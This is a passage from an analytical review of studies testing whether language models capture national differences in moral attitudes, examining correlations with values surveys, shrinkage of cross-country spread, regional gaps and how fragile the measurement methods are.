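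These results therefore give good support to the prediction about better questions, but less to the one about better models. On the World Values Survey, the small Phi-3 did better than the much larger Llama 3.3, and o1-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, came last. On Pew, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters almost matched GPT-4o.

With direct ratings, six of the 20 models scored above 0.81 on the World Values Survey, which is roughly the highest score the issue-only baseline could have. These six must have captured some differences between countries. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the other 14 did, because neither this study nor the earlier one ran its prompts without naming a country. Some of the gain from direct ratings may come from a better ranking of the issues. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.504 in the earlier study to 0.890 in this one, but too much else changed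 between the studies to attribute the rise to the new prompt alone.

The three-step prompt also changes several things at once, so it isn't clear whether recalling the norms, reasoning about them or averaging five replies helped most. Some models may have done worse because the software cut off each reply at the first blank line and counted a reply without a readable score as 0, the middle of the scale. A model that put blank lines between its three steps would have lost its score, and the researchers don't report how often this happened.

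The wording of the question matters for newer models too. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, using 13 combinations of a country and a language. In one version of the prompt the model had to answer as if it were a person from the country, and in another it had to predict how such a person would answer. They measured the gap between the model's answer and the country's real answers on a scale from 0, a perfect match, to 1.

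When GPT-5.4 was asked in English with no country named, its answers had a gap of about 0.34. Role play reduced the gap to 0.31, and prediction reduced it to 0.27. Prediction also gave a smaller gap than role play for Gemini and Qwen, but the two were practically equal for Claude. Gemini's results leave out about a fifth of the questions, on which it hedged or refused to answer.

Part of the 0.27 gap is unavoidable because the model gives one answer, while a country's respondents give many. If respondents were spread evenly over a ten-point scale, even the best single answer would leave a gap of 0.28. This is one reason to ask models for the share of people choosing each answer, as Daryani and colleagues did.

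The gains in Wedgwood and colleagues' study were largest on religion, gender roles and attitudes to work. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. This again suggests that models know more about the national differences that people often write about.

### Is the knowledge mostly about the West?

A model that knew how countries differ should describe Nigeria as accurately as Norway. In the *EvalMORAAL* study, correlations with survey responses averaged 0.82 in Western regions and 0.61 in other regions, and were lowest in Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. Ramezani and Xu found a similar divide with older models, and it remained when they compared equal numbers of countries from each group.

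Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, had models imitate 2,420 groups of people in 59 countries, defined by traits such as gender, age, education and income. The models matched the real answers more closely in wealthier and more technologically advanced countries. Adding information to the prompt often made the models more accurate and their accuracy more even, which fits the idea that some of the error comes from how the models are prompted.

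The size of the regional gap is hard to interpret because a correlation depends on how much a country's average answers vary from issue to issue, as well as on the model's errors. As an invented example, suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 in every country and are unrelated to the survey averages. In a country that accepts some acts and condemns others, so that its averages on the 19 issues have a standard deviation of 0.36, the correlation would be 0.82. In a country that condemns nearly everything, so that the standard deviation is only 0.19, the correlation would be 0.61. The whole gap could therefore arise even if the model's errors were equally large in every region.

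Eriksson and colleagues measured the size of the models' errors in points on the rating scale. Errors were smaller in more developed societies, with correlations between development and error of -0.52 to -0.77 depending on the model. More developed societies also tended to have more typical norms and larger differences between situations. Adjusting for both removed most of the link between development and error, and in some analyses all of it.

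Adjusting for how typical a society's norms are doesn't fully answer the objection. A model that knew nothing about a society could still do well if the society's norms were typical. A model would show knowledge by getting untypical societies right, so the adjustment may remove part of the failure critics have in mind.

The newest models are not consistently more accurate for Western countries than for others. In the study by Daryani and colleagues, the models placed Iran most accurately, with an average error of 0.09. They placed Thailand least accurately, with an average error of 0.40, which equals the average country's distance from the centre of the map. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst, although all three are rich and widely written about. Wedgwood and colleagues found that asking for a prediction helped most for Jordan in three of their four models, and that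 Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also ranked high. These countries' answers are far from the models' usual ones, so there was more room for improvement, but the models moved in the right direction.

On this evidence, models describe some countries much better than others. It is less clear that wealth or Western culture is the reason, and models could have real knowledge of many non-Western countries even if the average gap is large.

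### Which issues models get wrong

The *EvalMORAAL* study also reports the average absolute error on each issue, which is the average distance between a model's score and the national average. The table compares some of these errors with the spread between countries in the World Values Survey. For homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage, the errors appear to combine data from both surveys.

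| Issue | Error, three best models | Error, nine weakest models | Spread between countries (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex before marriage | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Homosexuality | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Euthanasia | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Divorce | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Casual sex | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| A man beating his wife | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Violence against other people | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
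| Stealing property | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

A predictor that gave every country the world average on an issue would have an average error no larger than the spread. If the national averages followed a bell curve, its error would be about four-fifths of the spread, or 0.28 for divorce and 0.37 for homosexuality. The three best models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro) did better than this on all five divisive issues in the table, while the nine weakest did worse on all of them.

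On violence and stealing, even the best models did far worse than a predictor that ignores countries. Countries differ little on these issues, so missing the differences can't explain much of the error. The models' estimates of how strongly people condemn these acts in general must have been wrong, or the models must have predicted national differences that don't exist. Political violence was the hardest issue in this study, with an error of 0.41 for the best models. It was also the hardest for the models that Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues tested, with an average error of 0.95.

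The figures for wife-beating are puzzling, though. The error averaged over all 20 models is about 0.49, and their reported mean score is -0.87. Both can be true only if the surveyed averages have a mean of at least -0.64, or about 2.6 on the ten-point scale. That seems lenient for an act on which countries agree almost as closely as they do on stealing. One of the figures may be wrong, or the two may come from different scoring methods.

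Absolute errors also don't show whether a model is too strict or too permissive. Ramezani and Xu checked this by comparing scores with survey averages separately for rich Western countries and for all others. For the other countries, GPT-3's log-probability scores overstated how acceptable people found political violence, wife-beating, the death penalty, suicide, abortion, euthanasia and casual sex. For rich Western countries, the scores understated how acceptable people found homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage.

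The older and smaller models made many of the same mistakes. All five models, including GPT-3 under both methods of questioning, rated abortion too favourably for the poorer or non-Western group, and divorce and sex before marriage too harshly for the rich Western group. The researchers list only errors that were too permissive for the poorer or non-Western group or too strict for the rich Western group. If a model was too permissive about political violence everywhere, the list would show the error only for the poorer or non-Western group.

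A model would make the errors on sex, marriage and abortion if its answers for different countries were too similar. Conservative countries would look too permissive and liberal ones too strict, even if the model ranked them correctly. This doesn't explain the errors on wife-beating, because countries hardly differ on it. GPT-3 may have relied on a stereotype of poorer countries as violent on that question. A stereotype like this makes a model's answers worse when a question names the country.

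## The case that models rank issues well but shrink differences between countries

A less favourable view is that language models have learned which acts people condemn more than others, but vary their answers too little between countries. Such a model would rate stealing as much less acceptable than divorce in both Germany and Malaysia. It would also rate divorce as more acceptable in Germany than in Malaysia, but by much less than the 0.61 difference between the two national averages. Correlations can't show this shrinkage because they ignore scale, so the evidence has to come from studies that measure spread, and there are fewer of these.

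### Five small models

Mohammadi and colleagues at Utrecht University measured how far apart the national averages lie on each issue and how far apart five language models put the countries. The models were GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, Meta's OPT, Alibaba's Qwen, and BLOOM, from an open research project. The largest has 774 million parameters, less than 1/200 of GPT-3's 175 billion. The researchers computed a log-probability score for every country and issue, took the variance across countries for each issue, and averaged the variances.

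| | Average variance, World Values Survey | Average variance, Pew 2013 | Mean score, World Values Survey | Mean score, Pew 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 0.075 | 0.138 | -0.576 | -0.244 |
| Qwen (500 million parameters) | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.242 | 0.221 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.323 | 0.160 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.411 | 0.227 |
| OPT (125 million) | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.104 | 0.248 |
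| BLOOM (560 million) | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.474 | 0.246 |

Countries differed less in every model than in the surveys. On homosexuality, the variance between countries was 0.209 in the World Values Survey and 0.002 in BLOOM (standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.04).

These variances are hard to compare directly because log-probability scores aren't in the survey's unit. A fairer measure is the ratio of the variance between countries to the variance between issue means, since any rescaling changes both by the same factor. The published figures are enough to calculate this ratio for the five most divisive issues in the World Values Survey. It is nearly 12 in the survey, while in the models it ranges from 0.14 in BLOOM to 0.68 in GPT-2 Medium.

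This comparison is somewhat biased against the models, because it uses the five issues on which real countries differ most. The models' scores varied more on other issues, such as suicide, which had the largest variance in GPT-2 Large, Qwen and BLOOM. But even for GPT-2 Medium, the two ratios differ by a factor of about seventeen, and the choice of issues probably doesn't explain all of that.

The models also failed to reproduce which issues divide countries most. Over the 19 issues, the correlation between the variance across countries in a model's scores and in the survey's ranged from -0.20 to -0.04. Homosexuality was among the three issues on which Qwen's scores varied least.

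Mohammadi and colleagues then tested whether the models' scores group countries the same way the survey answers do. They sorted the countries into clusters with similar survey averages, did the same with each model's scores, and rated the match on a scale where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means no better than chance. Qwen scored 0.215 on the World Values Survey, and the other four models scored between -0.018 and 0.034. When the researchers used only the most divisive issues, Qwen's score fell to -0.016. The highest score on the Pew issues was 0.126.

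In their last test, the researchers had the models compare countries. For each issue, they took the two clusters of countries whose survey averages differed most. Over 50 trials, they drew countries from these clusters and checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to people in two countries judging the issue similarly or differently. An earlier version of the study, *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* (2024), lists the three word pairs they used: similar and dissimilar, alike and unalike, aligned and misaligned.

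The models' accuracy on the World Values Survey issues was between 0.485 and 0.509, and guessing would give about 0.5. GPT-2 Large nearly always chose one kind of answer and BLOOM nearly always chose the opposite, so this test may mostly have measured each model's bias toward certain words. Only GPT-2 Medium's answers had a statistically significant link to the World Values Survey clusters, but its accuracy was 0.485, so the link ran slightly in the wrong direction.

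These results support the claim that models shrink differences between countries, but not the claim that they rank issues well. The average survey score is clearly negative, while all five models gave positive average scores, as if people accepted most of the acts. Divorce is the most accepted of the five divisive issues in the survey, yet GPT-2 Medium and OPT gave it their lowest score of the five. Models this small and old may have learned very little about moral opinion of any kind.

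### GPT-4o-mini in the languages of the survey

A stronger test of the view needs a model that ranks the issues reasonably well. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) used GPT-4o-mini and the 13 justifiability items that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. This left out sex before marriage, the most divisive issue, as well as stealing, terrorism and the three other questions about violence.

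The researchers asked the model each question word for word in the languages that interviewers had used in each country. They added an instruction to reply without comment and, where respondents had seen the scale on a card, wrote its numbers into the question. They asked each question ten times in each language and averaged the ratings. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted each language by its share of the interviews. In Nigeria's score, for example, the English answers count for about 55%, Hausa 28%, Yoruba 14% and Igbo 3%.

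This gave every country two lists of 13 numbers, one from people and one from the model. To measure how far apart two countries are, the researchers took the difference on each issue, squared it, averaged the squares and took the square root:

distance between X and Y = √(average over issues of (X's score − Y's score)²)

They computed this distance for every pair of countries, once from the survey and once from the model. Distances between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world were mostly smaller in the model than in the survey. Distances within the WEIRD group, and within the rest of the world, tended to be slightly larger, except between countries that share a language. The model's ratings matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

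Vicario and colleagues describe this as selective convergence between the two groups, but a simpler process could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model has one set of moral ratings, and each language shifts them a little in ways unrelated to what its speakers believe. Any two countries with different languages would be about equally far apart in the model's ratings, so countries with very different opinions would appear to have moved together and countries with similar opinions to have moved apart. The researchers found that languages with similar ratings did not clearly belong to the same families, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Under either explanation, the model's ratings lack the large real differences between countries. If the shifts are arbitrary, the small differences that remain are not evidence of cultural knowledge.

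### Compression by domain

The overall distances don't show the large differences between issues. For each issue, Vicario and colleagues subtracted the model's score from the survey's in every country. They then sorted the issues into four groups, each with a similar pattern of gaps across countries.

Civic cheating covers false benefit claims, fare-dodging, tax evasion and bribery. GPT-4o-mini rated all of these close to "never justifiable" in nearly every language, and its ratings differed very little between countries. People in most countries are more lenient, so the model was too strict almost everywhere.

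**Personal and bioethical issues** are homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. They include four of the five most divisive issues in the World Values Survey, and they account for most of the shrinking of differences between WEIRD countries and the rest. The model's ratings stayed near the range of opinion found in WEIRD countries, whatever the language. Its errors for those countries were fairly small and went in both directions, while its errors for other countries were much larger.

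The model seems to have been too permissive in most of those larger errors. Vicario and colleagues write in their results that it was more restrictive than people outside the WEIRD countries, but this must be a slip, because they also report that the gaps were mostly negative. They define a gap as the survey score minus the model's, so a negative gap means that the model was more permissive. They also note in their discussion that people in WEIRD countries accept these acts more than people elsewhere do. A model that gives WEIRD ratings in every language will therefore overstate how far people in most other countries accept divorce or homosexuality.

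**Suicide, prostitution and the death penalty** form a looser group. The model again rated these acts as more acceptable in non-WEIRD countries than people there do, but it erred in both directions for WEIRD countries. The researchers describe this shift as systematic in their results but play it down in their discussion, stressing that the two groups of countries have overlapping scores. A single average for such different acts is hard to interpret, since people in a country can reject suicide and strongly support the death penalty.

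**Political violence** was the only issue on which the model showed more spread than the survey. People in nearly all countries reject it, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings were often near the middle of the scale or at its extremes, depending on the language. The researchers suggest that the model's answer depends on how severe the violence seems from the wording and context. Political violence also had the largest errors of any issue in the *EvalMORAAL* study, and in the Utrecht study it was one of the two issues on which both GPT-2 models varied most between countries.

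The view therefore needs qualifying, because the model does not shrink differences between countries on every issue. It shrinks them most on the personal issues that divide countries most. It also ranks some issues poorly, placing political violence in the middle of the scale while condemning fare-dodging almost without exception.

### Does a language stand for a country?

Supporters of the models can accept all these figures and still reject the conclusion, because the prompts never mentioned a country. GPT-4o-mini gave its own answers in different languages and was never asked what Jordanians or Mexicans think. The method also rules out differences between some countries that share a language. Twelve countries and territories where all interviews were in Spanish, from Argentina to Venezuela, share one set of model scores, and seven Arabic-speaking ones share another.

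The study therefore shows what the chatbot might tell a person in Amman who asks about divorce in Arabic, which matters in its own right, but not what the model would have estimated for Jordan. To find that out, researchers have to name the country in the prompt and then measure how much the model's estimates vary between countries.

### Newer models that were told the country

Eriksson and colleagues measured this shrinkage in their study of everyday behaviour in 90 societies. For each of the 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, they divided a model's spread across societies by the survey's spread. The average ratio was below one half for all four models. They saw this result first with GPT-5 and registered it as a prediction before testing the other three.

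Within a society, the models spread their ratings of the 150 combinations more widely than people did, so they weren't simply avoiding large numerical differences. The view predicts this pattern of large differences between acts and small ones between societies.

The result also held under several changes to the method. The ratio stayed below 1 when the researchers asked how appropriate the behaviour was, rather than how people would rate it, and when they used a scale from 0 to 100. Correcting for noise in the survey raised the ratios only slightly, to between 0.47 and 0.54. Asking in the local language removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall, depending on the model. None of the models reproduced the surveyed difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic, although respondents in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

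However, a small spread isn't always a mistake. Someone who knows little about a society should guess close to the average, because more extreme guesses would usually be further from the truth. Ziaei (2026) makes a similar point about individual respondents in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*: when a prompt doesn't fully determine a person's answer, the best predictions vary less than the real answers. For countries, squared error is smallest when the ratio of the predicted spread to the real spread equals the correlation between the predictions and the survey. A model whose estimates correlate at 0.27 with the real ratings should therefore show only 27% of the real spread.

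Dividing the correlation by the spread ratio shows whether the model shrinks differences more than its imperfect correlation with the survey justifies. The result is the average gap in the survey for each point of difference in the model's estimates. If it is above 1, the model's differences are too small given that correlation, and if it is below 1, they are too large.

| Model | Spread, as a share of the survey's | Average correlation across societies | Survey gap per point of estimated gap (approximate) |
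|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

The last column is approximate because it uses averages over all 150 combinations. It suggests that when one of these models puts two societies a point apart, people's ratings in those societies differ by only about half to two-thirds of a point in the same direction. So the models understate how much societies differ overall but exaggerate many of the particular differences they predict. Widening their estimates would bring the total spread closer to the survey's but make the individual estimates worse. On everyday behaviour, the main problem seems to be a lack of knowledge about particular societies, though Eriksson and colleagues leave open whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts fail to bring it out.

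Smaller models in another study did compress differences that they had partly learned. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 42 questions from the European Social Survey. The models answered as 685 respondents from each of 30 countries, and Wang compared the resulting country averages with the real ones. When Qwen's prompt gave only the country's name, the median correlation across countries was 0.52, but the country averages had only 22% of the real spread. A one-point gap between two countries in Qwen's answers therefore corresponded to a gap of roughly 2.4 points in the survey. When the prompt fully described each respondent, the spread rose to 28% and the correlation fell to 0.44, so a one-point gap in Qwen's answers still corresponded to about 1.6 points in the survey.

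Qwen's averages were also much less accurate than those from a simple method that used no language model. Wang predicted each country's average from the averages of its neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.056 for this method and 0.180 for Qwen.

Results for the two broad value axes are more mixed. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) had Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 answer as the average person from a given country. Its answers moved towards that country's position on the map but consistently stopped short of it. The four models that Daryani and colleagues tested on the same kind of map showed between 65% and 109% of the real spread, so at least one didn't shrink the differences between countries at all. Those models estimated what share of a population would choose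 each answer, rather than answering as an average person. The two studies also used different models, so comparing them can't show whether the method or the model mattered more.

Another experiment by Abels and colleagues suggests that models can give answers far from their usual ones when the prompt describes a person's values instead of only naming a country. The researchers described individual respondents to the models, using those people's answers to other survey questions, and averaged the models' replies. This reduced the error for most combinations of model and country, with the largest gains for countries such as Ghana.

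In Ziaei's study of recent models, wife-beating is the only justifiability item reported to lose all differences. Ziaei gave the models short descriptions of real respondents, including their country. GPT-4o's answers did not vary. A version of the open model Tulu 3, further trained on survey answers, chose "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents in 11 countries. The real averages on the ten-point scale were 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria. On the scale from -1 to +1, Kenya's average is -0.46, and "never justifiable" is more than half a point below that.

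Ziaei mainly measures the spread of answers within a country, so most of the study doesn't bear on differences between countries. On this item, though, GPT-4o predicted the same answer for everyone, which removes differences both within and between countries. When Ziaei asked GPT-4o to state how answers would be distributed and then drew answers from that distribution, the spread returned, although fewer individual predictions were correct. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o had learned that everyone gives the same answer.

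### Towards the world average or towards the West

A model can shrink national differences in two ways that produce different errors. If its estimates for every country are too close to the world average, it will overstate how permissive conservative countries are and understate how permissive liberal ones are. If its estimates are too close to Western opinion, it will describe Western countries fairly well and make most of its errors elsewhere.

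GPT-3's errors on sex, marriage and abortion are consistent with its answers shifting towards the world average. GPT-4o-mini's errors on personal issues are consistent with a shift towards Western answers. The results of Abels and colleagues also fit a Western shift, because their country prompts worked fairly well for the United Kingdom and much worse for less represented countries. When they asked Gemma 4 to answer as a typical human, its answers fell among those of Catholic European countries.

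Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. For three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was second closest. But the ratings weren't especially close to what Americans said in the survey. On average, all four models rated everyday behaviour as less acceptable than respondents did.

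The direction in which estimates for countries shrink matters for the claim that models rank issues well. Shrinking towards the world average leaves the average for each issue unchanged, while shrinking towards Western opinion raises the model's averages for homosexuality and divorce but hardly changes them for stealing. In the second case, the model would also misjudge how accepted these acts are worldwide.

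### How compression and high correlations can both be true

A model can have a high pooled correlation and still shrink the differences between countries. In Wang's main experiment, the pooled correlation over all countries and questions was 0.82, but the median correlation for single questions was 0.44 and the spread between countries was 28% of the real spread. Wang reports the pooled figure only as a warning, because the questions used scales of different lengths and a model could do well just by giving larger numbers where the scale was longer.

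The justifiability items all use the same ten-point scale, so this problem doesn't arise, but differences between issues can still hide compression. The table below shows the pooled correlations that four imaginary models would reach on the World Values Survey if each had the correct average for every issue, using the same illustrative variance between issues as before (*B* = 0.05). Under these assumptions the issue-only baseline is 0.63.

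| Correlation across countries, within issues | Spread, as a share of the survey's | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A model that reproduced national differences as poorly as the models Eriksson and colleagues tested would still reach 0.64, barely above the baseline. The last two models match the 0.90 that Claude 3 Opus reached in the *EvalMORAAL* study, although one of them shows less than half the real spread.

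*EvalMORAAL* reports errors for single issues, but these only slightly narrow the estimate of how much models shrink differences between countries. Its three best models had an average error of 0.22 on casual sex and 0.25 on euthanasia. If the national averages roughly follow a bell curve and the models' other errors are unrelated to them, errors of this size mean that the models kept at least a fifth of the real differences on casual sex and at least about a tenth on euthanasia. The models could also have kept all of the differences and made unrelated errors. To find out, researchers would have to publish each model's standard deviation across countries for every issue, next to the survey's.

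## The case that the measurements are too fragile to decide

Both earlier views rely on the published scores. A third view is that these scores depend too much on the method to support either conclusion securely. Researchers have to choose a wording, a way of scoring, a scale and a rule for missing answers. A model that seems to reproduce the differences between countries might score poorly under other reasonable choices. The most direct evidence is that studies testing the same model against the same survey got very different results.

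### Same model, same survey, different results

Three of the studies come from one group in Utrecht: Mohammadi and colleagues' variance study of five small models, their earlier correlation study of 20 models, and *EvalMORAAL*. All figures in this table are for the World Values Survey.

| Model and measure | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, match with which issues are most divisive | -0.195 (variance study) | 0.734 (Ramezani and Xu) |
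| Llama 3.3 70B, pooled correlation, log-probability score | 0.036 (earlier correlation study) | 0.661 (*EvalMORAAL*) |
| GPT-4o, pooled correlation, direct rating | 0.504 (earlier correlation study) | 0.890 (*EvalMORAAL*) |

Wording alone could explain the first conflict. Ramezani and Xu got 0.734 with sentences that begin "In Malaysia…", but -0.357 when they repeated the test in an appendix with "People in Malaysia believe…". The variance study averaged each model's scores over both wordings, so its result unsurprisingly lies between the two. The high figure was odd in any case, because GPT-3, which is about 500 times larger than GPT-2 Medium, showed no significant match and put countries further apart on stealing than on abortion.

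The change of frame also affected the pooled correlations:

| Model | World Values Survey, "In Malaysia…" | World Values Survey, "People in Malaysia believe…" | Pew 2013, "In Malaysia…" | Pew 2013, "People in Malaysia believe…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.411 | 0.078 | 0.503 | 0.539 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.207 | -0.07 | 0.468 | 0.19 |

On the World Values Survey, GPT-3 scored far lower with the second frame than with no country in the sentence (0.346). Ramezani and Xu put the first frame in their main text because it gave better results overall. But they could only know this by comparing the scores with the survey, so their headline figures are probably somewhat too high.

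The frames don't explain every disagreement about the GPT-2 models. On Pew's questions, GPT-2 Large's scores correlated positively with the survey under both frames, yet the earlier correlation study, which averaged over the frames, found a correlation of -0.256. Averaging two sets of scores that each correlate positively with the survey can't produce a negative correlation, so something else reversed the sign. The most likely cause is the difference in scoring. Ramezani and Xu used the probability of the last token only, while the Utrecht group used the probability of the whole statement.

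The conflict over Llama 3.3 is harder to explain. Both studies used the instruction-trained version, the same two sentence frames and three of the same word pairs. *EvalMORAAL* replaced "ethically right / ethically wrong" and "ethical / unethical" with "acceptable / unacceptable" and "moral / immoral". It may also have averaged the log-probabilities of each ending's tokens instead of adding them up, since its main text describes an average but its appendix describes a sum. Either change could matter, and so could details the papers leave out, such as how the software formatted the sentences for a chat model. *EvalMORAAL* cites the earlier study but doesn't discuss the discrepancy. Publishing a separate correlation for each word pair would show whether the new words made the difference.

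For GPT-4o, the earlier study asked only for a number, while *EvalMORAAL* used its three-step prompt and averaged five replies. Averaging can explain only part of the rise, and the rest must come from the new prompt or other changes between the studies. If the errors in the five replies are independent, averaging divides their variance by five, which would raise a correlation of 0.504 to at most 0.79, even if random error were the only thing wrong with the single ratings.

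Averaging still matters a great deal because single replies are noisy. When the models in *EvalMORAAL* rated the same issue in the same country five times, their ratings had a variance of 0.12 on average. The variance between countries in the survey, averaged over the issues, is only 0.075. Two replies about one country could therefore easily differ more than the opinions of two countries do. However, the models that agreed better with the survey varied less.

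### Probabilities from closed models

The earlier correlation study could not get token probabilities for GPT-4o, yet *EvalMORAAL* gives the model a log-probability correlation of 0.795. Its appendix contains the formula that the researchers used to estimate missing probabilities from 20 one-token samples, where the count is how often the token they were looking for appeared:

log-probability ≈ log((count + 1) / (20 + 2))

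The appendix doesn't identify which models needed this estimate. The estimate is coarse because a token that never appears gets -3.09 whether its true probability is one in a hundred or one in a million. If neither "right" nor "wrong" appears in the samples, that pair of endings contributes nothing to the score. Single tokens also can't distinguish "morally good" from "morally bad" if both begin with the token "morally", and the appendix doesn't explain how the researchers dealt with this.

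Even exact probabilities may not match what a chatbot tells its users. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites earlier research in which the most probable first token often differed from the answer the model gave when it could write freely. A log-probability score and a direct rating can therefore differ for the same model even when neither contains a mistake.

### How scaling affects the spread

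Scaling can't explain the conflicting pooled correlations, because correlations don't depend on scale, but it can badly distort the spread between countries. Suppose a model's raw scores run from -1 to +1, so rescaling by the lowest and highest scores changes nothing. If one more country-issue pair has a raw score of -5, the range grows from 2 to 6. Every gap between the other scores then shrinks to a third of its size, and every variance among them to a ninth.

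The outlier also moves the zero point. A raw score of 0 means that the model assigns equal probability to approval and disapproval, but after rescaling it becomes +0.67. The variance study doesn't report how the models' scores were converted to the survey's scale. If they were rescaled this way, the positive averages of the five models don't show that the models assigned more probability to approval for most acts, because a few pairs with very low raw scores could have made the averages positive.

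### Missing answers and questions nobody asked

The Utrecht studies also changed how they treated people who gave no answer. The two earlier ones counted a missing answer as 0 on the scale from 1 to 10, and *EvalMORAAL* counted it as 0 after rescaling. In a country where 10% of respondents don't answer and the others average 4.0, the national average depends on the rule:

| Treatment of missing answers | Mean on the ten-point scale | National average |
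|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4.0 | -0.33 |
| Count them as 0 before rescaling | 3.6 | -0.42 |
| Count them as 0 after rescaling | not applicable | -0.30 |

*EvalMORAAL* counts missing answers as 0 after rescaling, which puts people who don't answer in the middle of the scale. This makes a country look more lenient on any act that most people condemn. Suppose that those who answer a question about stealing average -0.90 in two countries, but everyone answers in one country and 10% of people don't in the other. The rule moves the second country's average to -0.81. That gap of 0.09 is large for an issue on which the standard deviation between countries is only 0.12.

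Questions that interviewers never asked in a country cause a bigger problem. Ramezani and Xu had survey averages for 1,028 country-issue pairs, but *EvalMORAAL* reports correlations over all 1,045. It must therefore have assigned values to 17 pairs with no answers, and its rule scores each of them 0, as if people had given a neutral opinion. Under the earlier rule, the same pairs would get -1.22, which is below the bottom of the scale.

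With the same illustrative variance between issues as before (*B* = 0.05), two survey tables that differed on 17 pairs and agreed on the other 1,028 would correlate at only about 0.91. That difference is still too small to explain the conflicting results for Llama 3.3. The rule on missing answers could have caused the conflict by itself only if the two tables correlated at 0.77 or less.

None of the studies lists the 17 pairs. The sizes of Ramezani and Xu's training and test sets show that seven are in the 11 held-out countries and ten in the other 44, so more than one country is affected. Similarly, four are on the four held-out issues and 13 on the other 15. Interviewers asked about homosexuality or abortion in at least some conservative countries, where one might expect them to have skipped these questions. In the online IHSN survey catalogue, the entries for Pakistan and Jordan contain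 answers on homosexuality, and the entry for Egypt contains answers on abortion.

In Pakistan, 84 of 1,995 respondents (about 4%) gave no usable answer on homosexuality. The entries for Jordan and Egypt count every response as valid, yet the lowest value in each is -1, the code for "don't know". Averaging those columns without removing the code would introduce another error.

### Instability in other survey research

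Language models also give unstable answers to survey questions on other subjects. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models. The models tended to choose options in certain positions or with certain labels, such as "A". When the researchers randomised the order to correct for this, the answers moved towards an even split between the options. The models then seemed to best represent the groups whose own answers were closest to an even split.

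Answer order is still a problem in more recent work. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They measured how often different versions of a prompt produced the same answer, with 1 meaning always. On questions about beliefs and values, agreement was 0.93 when the researchers substituted near-synonyms, 0.89 when they paraphrased the instruction, and 0.33 when they reordered the options. The type of change mattered more for the World Values Survey questions than for any of the other five sets.

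In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order of the answer options shifted a small model's average response by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Order effects in human surveys are generally smaller. To address this, the researchers reversed the order in half of the samples.

This problem mainly affects prompts that list the possible answers. Ramezani and Xu's multiple-choice question for GPT-3 listed the approving answer first, and they report no test of the reverse order. Log-probability sentences and direct ratings contain no such list. A preference for the first option might also raise every country's score by a similar amount, which would leave the differences between countries intact.

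Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the effect of question format with real differences between countries. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 180 opinion questions, and varied the format by reversing the order of the answers or asking for an answer's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' average answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data.

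That benchmark is an average over many subjects. It corresponds to 0.23 on the scale from -1 to +1, which is half the standard deviation between countries on homosexuality. A change of format that obscures the differences between countries on a typical question could therefore still leave the largest moral differences visible.

Khan and colleagues also asked the models to answer as people from particular countries. With one published prompt, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between people in different countries. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. With either prompt, another country's answers were on average a better guide than the model's, but the large improvement shows that a bad prompt can make a model seem much less accurate than it can be.

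In another test, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. It favoured some countries when it had to choose, but when the scale included "no preference", it picked that option for every pair. They conclude that researchers should register their methods in advance, and add that these results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

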